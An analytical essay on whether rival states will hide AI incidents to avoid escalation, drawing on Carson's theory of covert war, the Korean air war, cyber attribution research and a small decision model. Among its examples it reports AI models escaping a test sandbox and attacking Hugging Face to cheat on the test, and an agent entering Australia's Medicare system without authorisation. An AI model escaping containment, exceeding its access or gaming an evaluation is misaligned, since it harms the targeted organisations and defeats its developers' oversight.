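# Whether rival states will conceal AI incidents to avoid escalation

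## What it means for states to conceal an AI incident

Rival governments sometimes keep quiet about hostile acts they have committed against each other, even when both know what happened. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reviews Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, which follows the practice from the Spanish Civil War to the American occupation of Iraq. Carson argues that governments do this to stop limited fights from growing. AI systems now play a part in espionage, cyberattacks and military intelligence, and some of them go wrong in ways that cross borders. It is unsettled whether governments will conceal these events too, and whether anyone should want them to. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or in which someone steals one, sabotages one or uses one in an attack. The incidents at issue here involve two rival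 states.

Suppose that engineers in state A find an AI agent in the computers that run the national power grid. An AI agent is a system that takes actions on computers to pursue a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. This one has copied passwords and mapped the substations, but the power is still on. A's intelligence service traces it to servers that belong to the government of a rival, state B. The scenario is plausible. Quartz (2026) listed attacks on power grids among the possible uses of advanced AI that Washington and Beijing are both grappling with. A's government now has to decide whom to tell, and it has four broad options.

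1. *Complete silence.* A removes the agent, or leaves it in place and watches it, and tells nobody outside a small circle. B does not learn that A has found anything.
2. *Private notification or protest.* A tells B's government about the intrusion without telling the public. A notification asks whether the agent is B's and what it is doing there; a protest takes that as settled and demands that B withdraw it.
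3. *Unacknowledged retaliation.* A disables something of B's and does not admit to it. B can guess the reason, while the public sees at most an unexplained failure. Winter-Levy mentions a reported American case, the Obama administration's decision to answer Russian interference in the 2016 election with covert cyber operations.
4. *Public attribution.* A publicly names B as the state it holds responsible, perhaps with evidence and sanctions to follow.

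A can move down this list more easily than up it. It can still protest after staying silent, but it cannot take back a public accusation against B. Private messages also tend to become public. Before the US and China had held their talks, The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* relayed a Japanese newspaper's account of what Washington meant to bring up.

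### Who knows, and who admits it

A has to consider several audiences, and it controls only some of them. B's government may know everything about the intrusion, because it sent the agent, or nothing, because the agent got in while doing another task. On A's side, officials are seldom the only people who know. The company that operates the grid probably noticed the trouble first, and the company that built the agent's model may have records of what the agent did. A's allies may share its intelligence or have the same vulnerability in their own networks. Researchers independent of both governments sometimes find traces on the open internet. A must also consider the public in each country, along with the press and the legislators who would take up the public's complaints.

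A government can be among the last to hear of an intrusion into its own systems. In June 2026 an agent from the American developer OpenAI got into a system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company did not tell the Australian government until September, according to The News International's *Australia says OpenAI AI agent hacked government system, but informed months later* (2026). Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had reached non-public files as well as public ones. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that revealed delays and worries in Canberra too. Australia and the United States are allies, so the case offers little evidence of how a rival would have reacted.

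In another case, outside researchers disclosed an incident before the company did. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to break into a US Department of Education website. Transluce also found rogue activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI.

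Hiding the grid intrusion from B serves a different purpose from hiding it from the public. If A conceals from B that it has found the agent, it is doing ordinary intelligence work. Without B's help, it can study what B is after, feed the agent false data and protect whatever source led it to B's servers. If A instead lets B see that it knows but says nothing in public, the incident stays secret only as long as B also keeps quiet. Meanwhile, A's voters do not call for revenge, because they do not know about the intrusion, and B's leaders can withdraw the agent without appearing to give in.

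Carson calls this collusion, and Winter-Levy explains that Carson mostly means tacit cooperation. Each rival keeps quiet about an act that both know of, without any explicit agreement, as Washington and Moscow did about the Soviet pilots who fought in Korea. The two governments withhold acknowledgement, which is a government's official public admission that an act took place or that it was responsible. An open secret is an act that is widely known but that the government concerned has not officially acknowledged. One of Winter-Levy's examples is the presence of Russians in eastern Ukraine. Anyone asking whether an AI incident will stay secret therefore also has to ask from whom, and whether it would matter if everybody knew about it but nobody admitted it.

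AI adds a complication that is rare in the older cases. A government that secretly sends troops abroad knows it has sent them, but B may not know that its agent is in A's grid. A's silence is then not collusion, because B does not know there is anything to conceal, and the agent may keep operating while A waits for B to take a hint. Private notification serves a different purpose here, because it tells B something it does not know. If B truthfully replies that it never gave such an order, A has little reason to believe it.

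Sometimes the state that conceals an AI incident is the one that made the mistake. Earlier in 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after determining that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) took the story from CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war." Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that the Pentagon declined to respond and that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry claimed not to know of the matter. An outsider cannot tell from that answer whether the Chinese government had never heard of the episode or knew about it and preferred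 not to discuss it.

### Four kinds of incident

Who finds out first, and how much the responsible state itself knows, depends on the kind of incident.

- *AI-enabled cyber operations*, in which a state uses AI to break into, spy on or damage another's computers. The victim, a security firm or the company whose model the attackers are using will usually notice first. The responsible state knows that it ordered the operation, though if agents did much of the work it may not know everything they touched.
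- *Theft or sabotage of models.* The main prize for a thief is the model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, because whoever copies them can run the model. (Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, copies some of its abilities without taking its weights; Huxiu reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of it in September 2026.) The thief or saboteur knows first, and the developer may learn late or never, since a copied file stays where it was and a sabotaged model can pass for a faulty one. The responsible state knows what happened if its own intelligence service did the job, and may not if a company or freelance hackers did.
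- *Autonomous weapon mishaps*, in which a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human approving each one hits something it should not have. The people under fire normally know first, and the unit that launched the weapon soon after. The responsible state knows that the weapon was its own, but it may need time with the weapon's records to learn why it fired.
- *Models acting outside their developer's control.* The victim often notices first, and may have no idea whose model it is dealing with. The state where the developer is based may know nothing until the developer speaks up, and the developer itself may not have noticed.

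A case from July 2026 illustrates the last of these. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test environment and reached the open internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of material that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced the attack on July 16, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that the models were its own, though no law required it to. Those five days did limited harm between two American companies. If the target had been a rival state's ministry, that state's government would have spent them guessing who was responsible.

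### Escalation, attribution, reporting and verification

Escalation is an increase in the scale, scope or violence of a conflict beyond limits the sides had observed. If states A and B have spied on each other's power grids for years but never shut one down, causing a blackout would be escalation, while another intrusion would not. A missile strike on the building that houses B's servers would be a much graver escalation. These limits are mostly unwritten, and the two governments may disagree about where they lie, so one side can cross a limit without meaning to.

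Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act. A government can do this without publicly naming anyone, so attribution and public attribution need separate terms. Investigators have to trace the act from the machines involved to the people who ran them, and from those people to a government. With an AI agent, they also have to determine whether anyone told it to do what it did. The traces in A's grid may look much the same whether B ordered the intrusion or the agent went beyond its instructions.

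Incident reporting means passing information about such events to somebody who can act on it. An incident reporting regime is a set of rules that require or invite developers or states to report AI incidents to a designated body. Wei and Heim (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025) count near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, as incidents, and on that definition the episode of the Chinese ship qualifies. They also point out that a reporting system can aim at learning from failures or at holding someone accountable for them, and that few systems manage both, since people who expect a fine do not volunteer information. Their framework includes security incidents, in which an outsider compromises the AI system, but the article covers only safety and rights incidents, so the theft of a model falls outside its scope.

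Reports of this sort usually go from a company or user to a domestic authority, which is different from one government notifying another. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposed a line for warnings between governments. The two governments agreed on a line of this general kind in September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Karson and Koh set a higher threshold than Wei and Heim, since an incident must endanger life or property in a way that requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their line would carry technical facts about malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors and theft by third parties, and would leave hostile acts clearly attributed to a state to other channels. This is a sensible way to keep accusations out of a technical exchange. But the grid intrusion belongs on such a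 line only if B's agent strayed, not if B sent it, and when a call would help most, A may be unable to tell which happened.

Parties to an agreement use verification to check that the others comply. For example, states A and B might promise to keep AI agents out of each other's power grids. A then finds evidence that B broke the promise, or at least failed to control its agents. But the evidence comes from A's secret access to B's servers, and B will close off that access once A reveals the evidence. A state faces this kind of disclosure dilemma when it can prove a violation only by revealing sensitive information or its sources.

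### Three views

One view is that rivals will mostly keep quiet about AI incidents and that this limits war. It extends to AI Carson's argument that secrecy about covert intervention shields leaders from hawkish opinion at home and signals restraint to the other side. A second view is that AI incidents will become known even if governments want to hide them, because too many companies, researchers and officials find out about them. A third view is that governments should disclose incidents, because silence keeps developers, regulators and other states from learning about dangers they share.

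People can combine parts of these views. They may expect rivals to keep quiet and deplore it, or expect every incident to leak but think the leaks harmless as long as no government confirms them. The disagreement depends on narrower questions. How many of the people who know about an incident can two governments keep quiet? If the facts get out anyway, does refusing to acknowledge them still restrain anyone? Does the responsible state know enough about what its own system did to learn anything from the other side's silence? Can governments warn each other and anyone else who needs to know while keeping the incident from the public? If silence occasionally prevents a war, how many uncorrected failures does that justify?

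## The view that rivals will keep quiet and that this limits war

People who expect silence about AI incidents to help keep the peace can draw on a theory about older wars. In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) argues that great powers often hide their interventions in other countries' wars, and rivals that find out often help keep the secret, because both sides fear a larger war. Fooling the enemy cannot be the whole reason for the secrecy, since other major powers almost always detect the intervention.

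### How silence could keep a war small

The larger war Carson has in mind is one that spreads across a region or further, or in which major powers openly fight each other on a large scale. Hawks at home can push leaders into such a war against their wishes. When people learn that a rival's soldiers are killing their own, they want retaliation, and a leader who holds back loses political support. If that leader gives in, the rival's leader soon faces the same demand. Leaders can also end up in a large war by misreading each other. Each government tends to assume the worst about the other's aims, so it may mistake a limited move for the start of an unlimited war.

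Secret intervention is supposed to reduce both dangers. Suppose state A is fighting a local war and state B secretly sends pilots to help A's opponent. A's voters do not know about the pilots, so they do not demand that A bomb B's airfields. A's intelligence service does know, and it can see B's efforts to hide them. Shulsky's (2019) review, *Secret Wars*, describes how this secrecy handicaps B. B may have to send fewer aircraft and leave some weapons at home, its supply lines become less efficient, and it gets no public credit for standing by its ally. A government determined to win by any means would not accept these handicaps. A can therefore conclude that B is willing to fight in the local war but not to risk a general one.

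A still has to decide whether to expose B. In an E-International Relations interview (*Austin Carson*, 2019), Carson says that silence is hard to understand given the political scientist James Fearon's influential argument that rivals have strong incentives to mislead each other about their strength and resolve. If Fearon is right, A should want to expose B's pilots, if only to reveal B's weaknesses and speed up countermeasures. Carson replies that exposing B would reduce A's control over the war, because A's public would then have a say in what happens next. It would also suggest to B that A cares little about the limits both have been observing. By keeping quiet, A keeps more control and shows B that it wants the war to stay contained.

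Carson's account draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. People play their parts on a front stage, where everyone can see them, and do things backstage that do not fit those parts. As Winter-Levy explains, Goffman noticed that even rivals help to keep up the performance, because both want a stable understanding of what sort of encounter they are in. For example, two colleagues who shouted at each other before a meeting may be civil during it, and neither mentions the shouting. In Carson's version, the performance is a limited war and the audience is the public at home, especially its hawks. The rival government is a fellow actor that can see what happens backstage and has its own reasons for not telling the audience.

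The comparison helps explain Carson's oddest claim, that an open secret can still restrain a war. Once newspapers have reported B's pilots, A's hawks know about them, so silence protects A's leaders much less. But A can still tell from B's denials that B does not want a confrontation, and B can tell from A's refusal to comment that A does not want one either. Acknowledgement also has legal consequences. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot serve as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. If B denies having sent pilots, it will struggle to cite their deployment later as a precedent.

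It is less clear that rivals read such signals correctly. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, discusses a related article by Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo. They use the Cold War interventions in Angola and Afghanistan to argue that covert action can show resolve because it uses up resources, risks a response in kind and may get leaders into trouble at home. O'Rourke points out that open action seems to involve more of all three, so a rival could just as well take covert action for weakness. Governments also hide things for many reasons, and a rival may not realise that anyone is sending it a message. This is a serious problem for the part of the theory that concerns miscommunication, because a state that mistakes its rival's restraint for timidity may push harder.

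Carson means his theory to explain only some kinds of secrecy. The political scientists John Schuessler, Jessica Weeks and Dan Reiter set out its limits in their reviews for *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a written exchange with Carson introduced by Goddard (2020). The theory covers local wars that are already under way, involve major powers in some way and have not yet become large. Carson assumes that opinion at home then favours firmness and retaliation. Within those limits, he expects governments to hide an intervention when it could lead to a clash between great powers or would carry the war into new territory. He expects a rival that detects the intervention to keep quiet if nobody else is exposing it. In the interview he adds that he means sustained covert campaigns in wars that could plausibly grow. This excludes peacetime covert action and isolated raids that involve no other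 major power, such as American raids into Pakistan. He thinks other considerations often explain the secrecy in those cases.

### The air war over Korea

Carson's best-known case is the Korean War, which he had already written about in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015). North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States sent troops under the UN flag. John Davies of the State Department expected the Soviet Union to avoid an open fight, because it was "playing with the volatile fire of American democracy." The Soviet Union did keep its infantry out, but Soviet crews took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until the spring of 1953.

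*Covert Wars, To What End?* (Preble 2019) repeats Carson's account of an absurd precaution under Stalin, an order that Soviet pilots use only memorised Chinese words over the radio, even during dogfights. One veteran recalled that in the first real fight they forgot the Chinese and most of their Russian except the swear words.

*The SIGINT Background* (Hatch and Benson, 2000), a short history of American codebreaking and eavesdropping in the Korean War, describes how the Americans detected Soviet air operations. By early July 1950 they had noticed that the Soviet air force had set up a radio network in China to serve airfields in Korea and Manchuria. After March 1951 intercepted messages showed Soviet controllers directing fighters over the far north of Korea. In late April eavesdroppers learned that Soviet aircraft were boxing in an American squadron, and they warned it in time to escape.

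Estimates of the Soviet effort grew as the war went on. Winter-Levy cites CIA reports that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved and were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952) relayed an Air Force study of radio traffic from March to May 1952, which found that Soviet pilots were flying about three quarters of the MiG-15 jets that fought over North Korea, and Chinese pilots only about a tenth. Schuessler gives a later estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews. That figure covers the whole war, so it need not contradict the CIA's. According to Soviet records, these crews shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft, though this is the Soviets' count of their own successes.

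By July 1952 the American intelligence agencies agreed that a "de facto air war" existed between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. They wrote this in a top secret estimate that the State Department has since published as *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*. The estimate is also good evidence for Carson, because the agencies thought that the Kremlin had tried to limit its own role and wanted to avoid a global war over Korea. They thought it unlikely that Moscow would see a way to send Soviet-manned aircraft over UN-held territory without a grave risk of such a war. At least in this case, the side that detected the other's involvement recognized its restraint and did not mistake it for preparation for a wider war.

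Washington nevertheless told the public nothing. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, worried that hawks would push the country into wider military operations that it had no interest in. The silence lasted for decades. Soviet veterans began to talk about their part in the dogfights in 1989, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991). Much of the American paperwork came out even later. The CIA's *Baptism By Fire*, a collection of more than 1,300 documents on Korea, appeared for the sixtieth anniversary of the war's outbreak.

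Fear of escalation was probably not the only reason for the American silence. Hatch and Benson report that American eavesdroppers passed the enemy controllers' instructions to US pilots almost as they heard them, disguised as radar readings. When this source was working, American pilots shot down many more MiGs for each aircraft they lost. An announcement that Russians were flying the MiGs might have led Moscow to ask how Washington knew. The Americans had already lost access to Soviet ciphers in 1948, after a Soviet agent inside their codebreaking service revealed it. Secrecy also gave officials more freedom from Congress. Preble quotes a State Department memo that recommended keeping open the option of limited military action against Soviet forces without a formal declaration of war.

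The Korean records show that officials feared the effects of publicity and that the rivals kept a shared silence through years of lethal combat. But no one can say for certain that the war would have spread if President Truman had announced what he knew. The two governments also limited where their aircraft flew and what they bombed, and these limits may have mattered more than the silence.

### Spain, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq

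Carson traces the practice to the First World War, when leaders saw how easily a regional war could become a general one. Aircraft and submarines then made it easier to use force anonymously. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union intervened covertly. German officials tracked what the Soviets were doing and adjusted their secret role to avoid emboldening hawks in Britain and France.

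During the Vietnam War, the United States fought openly in South and North Vietnam and covertly in Laos, and American leaders kept quiet about their rivals' covert intervention. In Afghanistan in the 1980s, the United States sent aid to the resistance through Pakistan and tried to hide it, because officials feared that exposure would lead the Soviet Union to attack Pakistan. President Reagan authorised more sophisticated weapons in March 1985. The press covered the programme widely, but the administration kept concealing parts of it. Carson's last case is the American occupation of Iraq, where Iran secretly armed Shiite militias and the Bush administration at first helped to hide it.

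According to Schuessler, Carson's theory got 12 of 16 interventions right "in terms of both outcome and process." Roughly, this means that governments chose secrecy or openness as Carson would predict, and that the records show they did so for the reasons he gives. This is a good score for a theory about secret decisions, but it supports his account of whether and why rivals keep quiet much more than the claim that their silence limits war. Carson chose wars that fit his theory's scope, and none of them grew into a world war, so we cannot use the score to estimate how often silence fails to prevent one.

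The Iraq war also provides some evidence against the theory. In 2007 the Bush administration reversed course and publicised Iran's role in an insurgency that was killing American soldiers. Preble argues that if the public were as hawkish as Carson supposes, support for attacking Iran should have surged, and it did not. Americans may have been tired of war by then, and the same disclosure in 2003 might have had a different effect. If so, hawkish pressure depends on the public mood, and a government deciding whether to disclose an incident has to judge that mood instead of assuming it is hawkish.

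### The roundtable's objections and Carson's replies

Weeks doubts that leaders are as selfless as the theory needs them to be. In Carson's account, leaders judge secrecy by its effect on national security, whereas many political scientists think leaders care most about staying in office. A leader who responds to a rival in secret appears to be doing nothing. If the secret then comes out, voters may feel that the leader went behind their backs, even if they would have approved of the policy. Weeks notes that the book has only one substantial case of a democracy intervening covertly without also acting openly, the American operation in Afghanistan.

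Carson concedes that leaders' motives are more complicated than his theory allows and that he did not develop the cost of looking weak. But he guesses that leaders who drag their countries into a very large war seldom survive it politically, so their self-interest mostly favors restraint. He also thinks leaders can reassure hawks without a public announcement. Lyndon Johnson fought openly in Vietnam while hiding the riskier operations in Laos. A president could brief a congressional intelligence committee behind closed doors about a covert cyber retaliation, partly to show its more hawkish members that something was being done. This answer is reasonable for a government that has responded in secret, but one that has decided not to respond at all would have nothing to show the committee.

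Weeks's second worry is that regime type may explain both the danger of escalation and the secrecy, leaving little for fear of escalation to explain. Leaders partly create the risk of escalation by choosing aggressive policies. Autocrats face fewer penalties at home for losing wars, so they may take more risks, and they also find it easier to keep secrets. Carson replies that opponents and third parties also help determine how dangerous a situation becomes. He adds that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention, and that both Nazi Germany and the United States covered for rivals. This variety makes it hard to believe that regime type explains everything. Secrecy may still be easier for some regimes than for others, which matters here because Washington and Beijing would both have to keep silent.

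Schuessler sees a tension between the claims that every major power wants to avoid a large war and that such a war is hard to prevent. He asks why, if everyone really wanted to avoid it, hawks would have so much influence and rivals would find it so difficult to reassure each other. He suspects that moderate stakes explain much of the restraint. The outside powers in Carson's cases cared enough to intervene but could accept losing, so they could keep their part small and hidden. Schuessler concludes that the same pattern would not hold in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes are high.

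Carson answers that escalation can be inadvertent. One side retaliates a little too hard, the other responds, and they end up in a war neither chose. This explains how governments could fear a war that nobody wants, but it does not directly address the point about Taiwan. If one side would rather escalate than lose the island, it has little reason to help a rival save face. Taiwan is where the United States and China seem most likely to fight, so this is a large exception when applying the theory to their AI incidents.

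Schuessler also asks how secrecy can be a way round hawks in Carson's book and a way round doves in much other research, including Schuessler's own. Carson compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife. A government may hide civilian deaths from a drone strike on Monday to avoid criticism from doves, and on Tuesday hide a regional power's support for a militia to avoid calls for revenge. I think this is right as far as it goes, but

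 it makes any single silence hard to interpret. Shulsky adds that a government may say nothing about a rival's act because complaining without doing much would advertise its weakness, or because the news would frighten a dovish public. Warner (2019), in *A Matter of Trust*, adds the wish to look law-abiding to potential allies. An observer who sees two governments keeping quiet cannot assume that they are trying to prevent a war.

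Reiter worries about the evidence, because states that want secrecy often destroy or withhold records. The gaps are likely to be worst for recent interventions, small ones and those by authoritarian governments. Half a century later, nobody has reliable figures for how many Soviet troops served in Vietnam or how many died there. Carson agrees that scholars should admit more uncertainty, and adds that standard datasets of wars contain errors about who fought in them. Korea is better documented than most cases because historians also have Soviet papers such as the Wilson Center's *Report from the 64th Fighter Aviation Corps of the Soviet Air Forces* (1953), which counts aircraft shot down and explains why the fighters had become less effective.

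Reiter also asks why denial should matter when everyone knows the truth. In a partial reply, Carson points to the difference between acknowledged and unacknowledged intervention, and to Goffman's work on how people manage appearances. He also suggests experiments on how publics and elites react to open secrets. Until there are more results of that kind, the claim that an unadmitted act provokes less than an admitted one rests mainly on the historical cases.

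### An illustrative decision model

A small model illustrates how these considerations trade off. Its numbers are hypothetical, and only their relative sizes matter. In the earlier example, state A found an AI agent in its power grid. Suppose A can publicly name B, protest in private or stay silent. A would lose 100 units if the incident escalated, and the probability of escalation is 8% if A names B publicly, 2% if it protests in private and 1% if it stays silent.

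But A also has to consider further attacks. Carson accepts that collusion probably creates a moral hazard, because an intervener that does not expect exposure has less reason to stay out. In the model, the expected loss from repeat attacks is therefore 3 after publicity, 4 after a private protest and 6 after silence. If A conceals the incident, the facts leak with probability *q*, in which case A loses 10 in trust.

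| A's response | Expected cost of escalation | Repeat attacks | Leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Private protest | 2 | 4 | 10*q* | 6 + 10*q* |
| Silence | 1 | 6 | 10*q* | 7 + 10*q* |

Private protest is better than publicity when *q* is below 0.5, and silence is better than publicity when *q* is below 0.4. Silence is never the best choice here, because private protest always leaves A one unit better off. Silence's slightly lower risk of escalation would make it better than private protest only if A put the harm from escalation above 200. So even someone who accepts Carson's account of escalation may have reason to prefer private protest to silence.

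The result depends on how people react to publicity. If Preble is right about the public and the risk after publicity is only 3%, then the total loss from publicity is 6, and private protest is not better at any value of *q*. The model also favors concealment in one respect, because it counts a leak only as an embarrassment. If a leak also raises the risk of escalation to the 8% that follows publicity, private protest is better than publicity only when *q* is below about 0.31, and silence is better than publicity only when *q* is below about 0.24.

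### Which of Carson's conditions AI incidents meet

AI incidents most easily meet the condition that both sides fear a large war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither has an obvious interest in fighting over a hacked power grid. Schuessler's exception still applies, because if an incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan, one side might fear losing more than escalation. Hawkish pressure is also plausible, but it probably depends on the harm. An agent that copies passwords kills nobody, unlike the Soviet pilots who were killing Americans. Research on cyber escalation is relevant to how strongly people react to incidents without deaths.

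Many AI incidents do not meet the condition that a war is already under way. An intrusion into a power grid in peacetime is closer to the covert action that Carson leaves out than to the Korean air war. An autonomous weapon that hits a great power's advisers during a proxy war would fit Carson's cases much better. Governments have plenty of other reasons to keep quiet about peacetime incidents, but the evidence from Carson's wars does not show that their silence would prevent escalation.

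Secrecy may also be weaker evidence of restraint than it was in Korea. Stalin accepted handicaps to hide his pilots, and American analysts could infer restraint from that. A state that sends an AI agent to spy on a power grid would hide it anyway, because the operation would fail if the victim noticed. The victim therefore learns little from the secrecy about whether the other state is willing to limit the conflict.

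The rivals Carson studied also knew whose forces they were dealing with. The Americans could hear Soviet controllers directing the fighters, and Moscow knew that it had sent the pilots. When an AI agent may have strayed, both governments can be unsure whose it is, which gives A a further reason to prefer a private protest to silence.

The most doubtful condition is that few people know. In Korea the proof was mostly in military intercepts, and governments controlled the people who handled them. Warner argues that covert action has always had to stay small to stay deniable, and that cyberspace now lets states run similar operations on a much larger scale. An operation that reaches thousands of computers leaves traces with the companies that own them and the firms that protect them. Carson expects a rival to keep quiet only when others are not exposing the act, so A and B would need many people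 to stay silent who have no stake in helping either government save face.

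## The view that AI incidents will not stay hidden

Outsiders can now see much that only intelligence services used to see, and AI companies hold much of the evidence about what their own models did. A government may also not try to keep a rival's incident secret, because it may gain more by accusing the rival than by helping to conceal what happened.

### Observers outside government

Winter-Levy complains that Carson gives only cursory attention to how visible covert action has become. Commercial satellites, smartphones, social media, whistleblowers and private intelligence firms have made exposure more common. For example, after Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain, the research group Bellingcat apparently worked out who they were. Newspapers reported that the British government heard about some of these findings only shortly before the public did, which left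 it little time to decide whether to keep quiet. Carson answers that states have adapted to new technology before and may rely more on open secrets.

Soldiers and bystanders also carry cameras now. In 2014, photos from personal phones proved that Russian troops were in eastern Ukraine (de Buchet 2025, *Crisis of Secrecy*). Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, count the political scientists Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky among the scholars who expect covert action to decline, because communications technology lets ordinary people collect and share evidence that undermines a denial. According to de Buchet, Poznansky later found that leaders know about this risk and authorise covert action more cautiously because of it. If so, some incidents will never happen, because the state that would have caused them expects to be caught.

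Joseph and Malis (2026), in *Cover Stories*, point out that even without a photograph or a leak, people can infer that a government was responsible from circumstantial evidence, such as who stood to gain. But their mathematical model suggests that a government can counter this by pairing the covert action with an ineffective public one that seems to explain the result. For example, state A might secretly sabotage the training of state B's models and announce new limits on chip exports in the same month. Outsiders would then blame the limits for B's slow progress.

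Most of this research concerns troops, weapons and human agents, which people can see. It applies well to an autonomous drone that hits the wrong village. But satellites cannot photograph someone copying model weights or an AI agent collecting passwords in a power grid. The outsiders who might notice these incidents are security firms, researchers who study internet traffic, and the companies whose computers or models the attackers used. There are fewer of them than people with phones in eastern Ukraine, and a government can more easily find them and ask them to delay disclosure.

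### What AI developers see and what they publish

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can examine what users ask the model to do. If a state's hackers are using it to plan break-ins, the developer may notice before any victim does. Publishing lets the developer warn other companies, show customers that it catches abuse, and give its own account before a journalist does. But publishing may also invite lawsuits, reveal how it detects attackers, or anger a government that buys its products. Developers are probably more willing to disclose misuse than theft, because a company looks vigilant when it bans hackers' accounts but careless when it loses its model weights.

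The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) credits Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, with regularly publishing comprehensive reports on real attempts to misuse its models, including how it detected and responded to them. But the institute found no framework committing Anthropic to report serious incidents, so the company largely decides what to reveal. In November 2025, Anthropic publicly accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using Claude in a spying campaign, a kind of charge that governments usually make.

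Chinese AI companies seem to publish much less about risks than American ones. *The AI Threat Transparency Gap*, from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed whether thirty American and Chinese AI companies published detailed information about novel risks involving their products, services or consumers. It found that 60% of the American companies did, compared with none of the Chinese companies.

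The comparison covers few companies (if half of the thirty were American, 60% would be nine), and a company can meet the standard without disclosing an incident between two states. It also counts only what companies voluntarily tell the public. Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to inform the authorities when they detect misuse, as the Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025, so a company that publishes nothing may still tell its government a great deal. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers thought such rules gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability on some indicators than Western ones. The American Security Project, the think tank behind *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), is also not neutral. It published this result under a campaign that wants an "open world" led by the United States to win the AI race.

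Even so, the gap in public reporting is probably real. An American developer that catches Chinese hackers may announce it even if Washington would have preferred silence, while a Chinese developer that catches American hackers will more likely tell Beijing, which can then decide whether to disclose it. Washington would therefore find tacit collusion harder to sustain, and Beijing might not believe that an American company had published without official approval.

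In the decision model above, private protest is better than public attribution only if the chance of a leak is below one half. That chance could well be above one half if an American developer has already noticed the incident.

### Why a government may want exposure

*Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, by the cybersecurity researcher Egloff, argues that public attribution serves purposes that include disrupting the attacker in the short term. When the US National Security Agency and the FBI exposed malware used by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, they helped defenders find it and left the GRU to work out how they had discovered it and build something new.

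Over time, a government can use accusations to establish which behaviour it will not accept. Accusers often keep their evidence secret, so they are easier to believe when allies support them. Groups of states made joint accusations over the WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks, for instance. Accusations can also help build international law. When Georgia called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty, it put on record what it thought the law forbade.

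AI incidents suit these purposes rather well. Governments have agreed on few rules about what AI agents may do in another country's networks, so those that want rules have a reason to publicise what they regard as violations. An incident also gives officials who favour export controls a concrete argument for them. Public attribution is no longer unusual either. Egloff (2019) wrote in *Contested Public Attributions of Cyber Incidents and the Role of Academia* that it had gone from incredibly rare to regular within five years.

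Governments still choose which intrusions to expose. Egloff advises them to decide which ones to stay silent about, and warns that steady accusations can give the public a skewed picture of cyber conflict and deepen hostility towards particular countries. Some of the accused do not mind the publicity, and a few may enjoy it. In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Egloff and Smeets (2023) offer a framework for weighing the trade-offs of attribution.

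Some attackers want to be known. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) argues that whether an attacker claims an attack depends on its goal. A spy gains nothing by claiming an intrusion and may lose access. A state that wants to coerce its victim has to show what it can do, but it can do so privately, so that the victim can give in without public pressure to retaliate. Political hacking groups such as the Syrian Electronic Army want credit and are harder to punish than states, so they often claim their attacks openly. An activist group that used an AI agent to attack a ministry would probably do the same.

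Poznansky and Perkoski also point out that an outsider cannot tell whether a victim does not know who attacked it or is pretending not to know. This weakens the case that incidents will be exposed, because the growing number of public attributions shows only that governments expose more intrusions than they used to. If the total number of intrusions has grown, governments may be hiding more as well.

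### The Chinese balloon of 2023

The best-documented recent case of two rivals dealing with an awkward incident before the public knew of it is the Chinese balloon incident of 2023, which did not involve AI. On January 28, the balloon entered American airspace over Alaska. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, tracked it into Canada and then back over the northern United States on January 31. President Biden learned of it that day, according to testimony in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *The People's Republic of China's High Altitude Surveillance Efforts* (2023). Secretary of State Antony Blinken was about to visit Beijing. On the evening of February 1, while the public still did not know about the balloon, he and his deputy summoned China's top diplomat in Washington and protested in private, as CNN (2023) reported.

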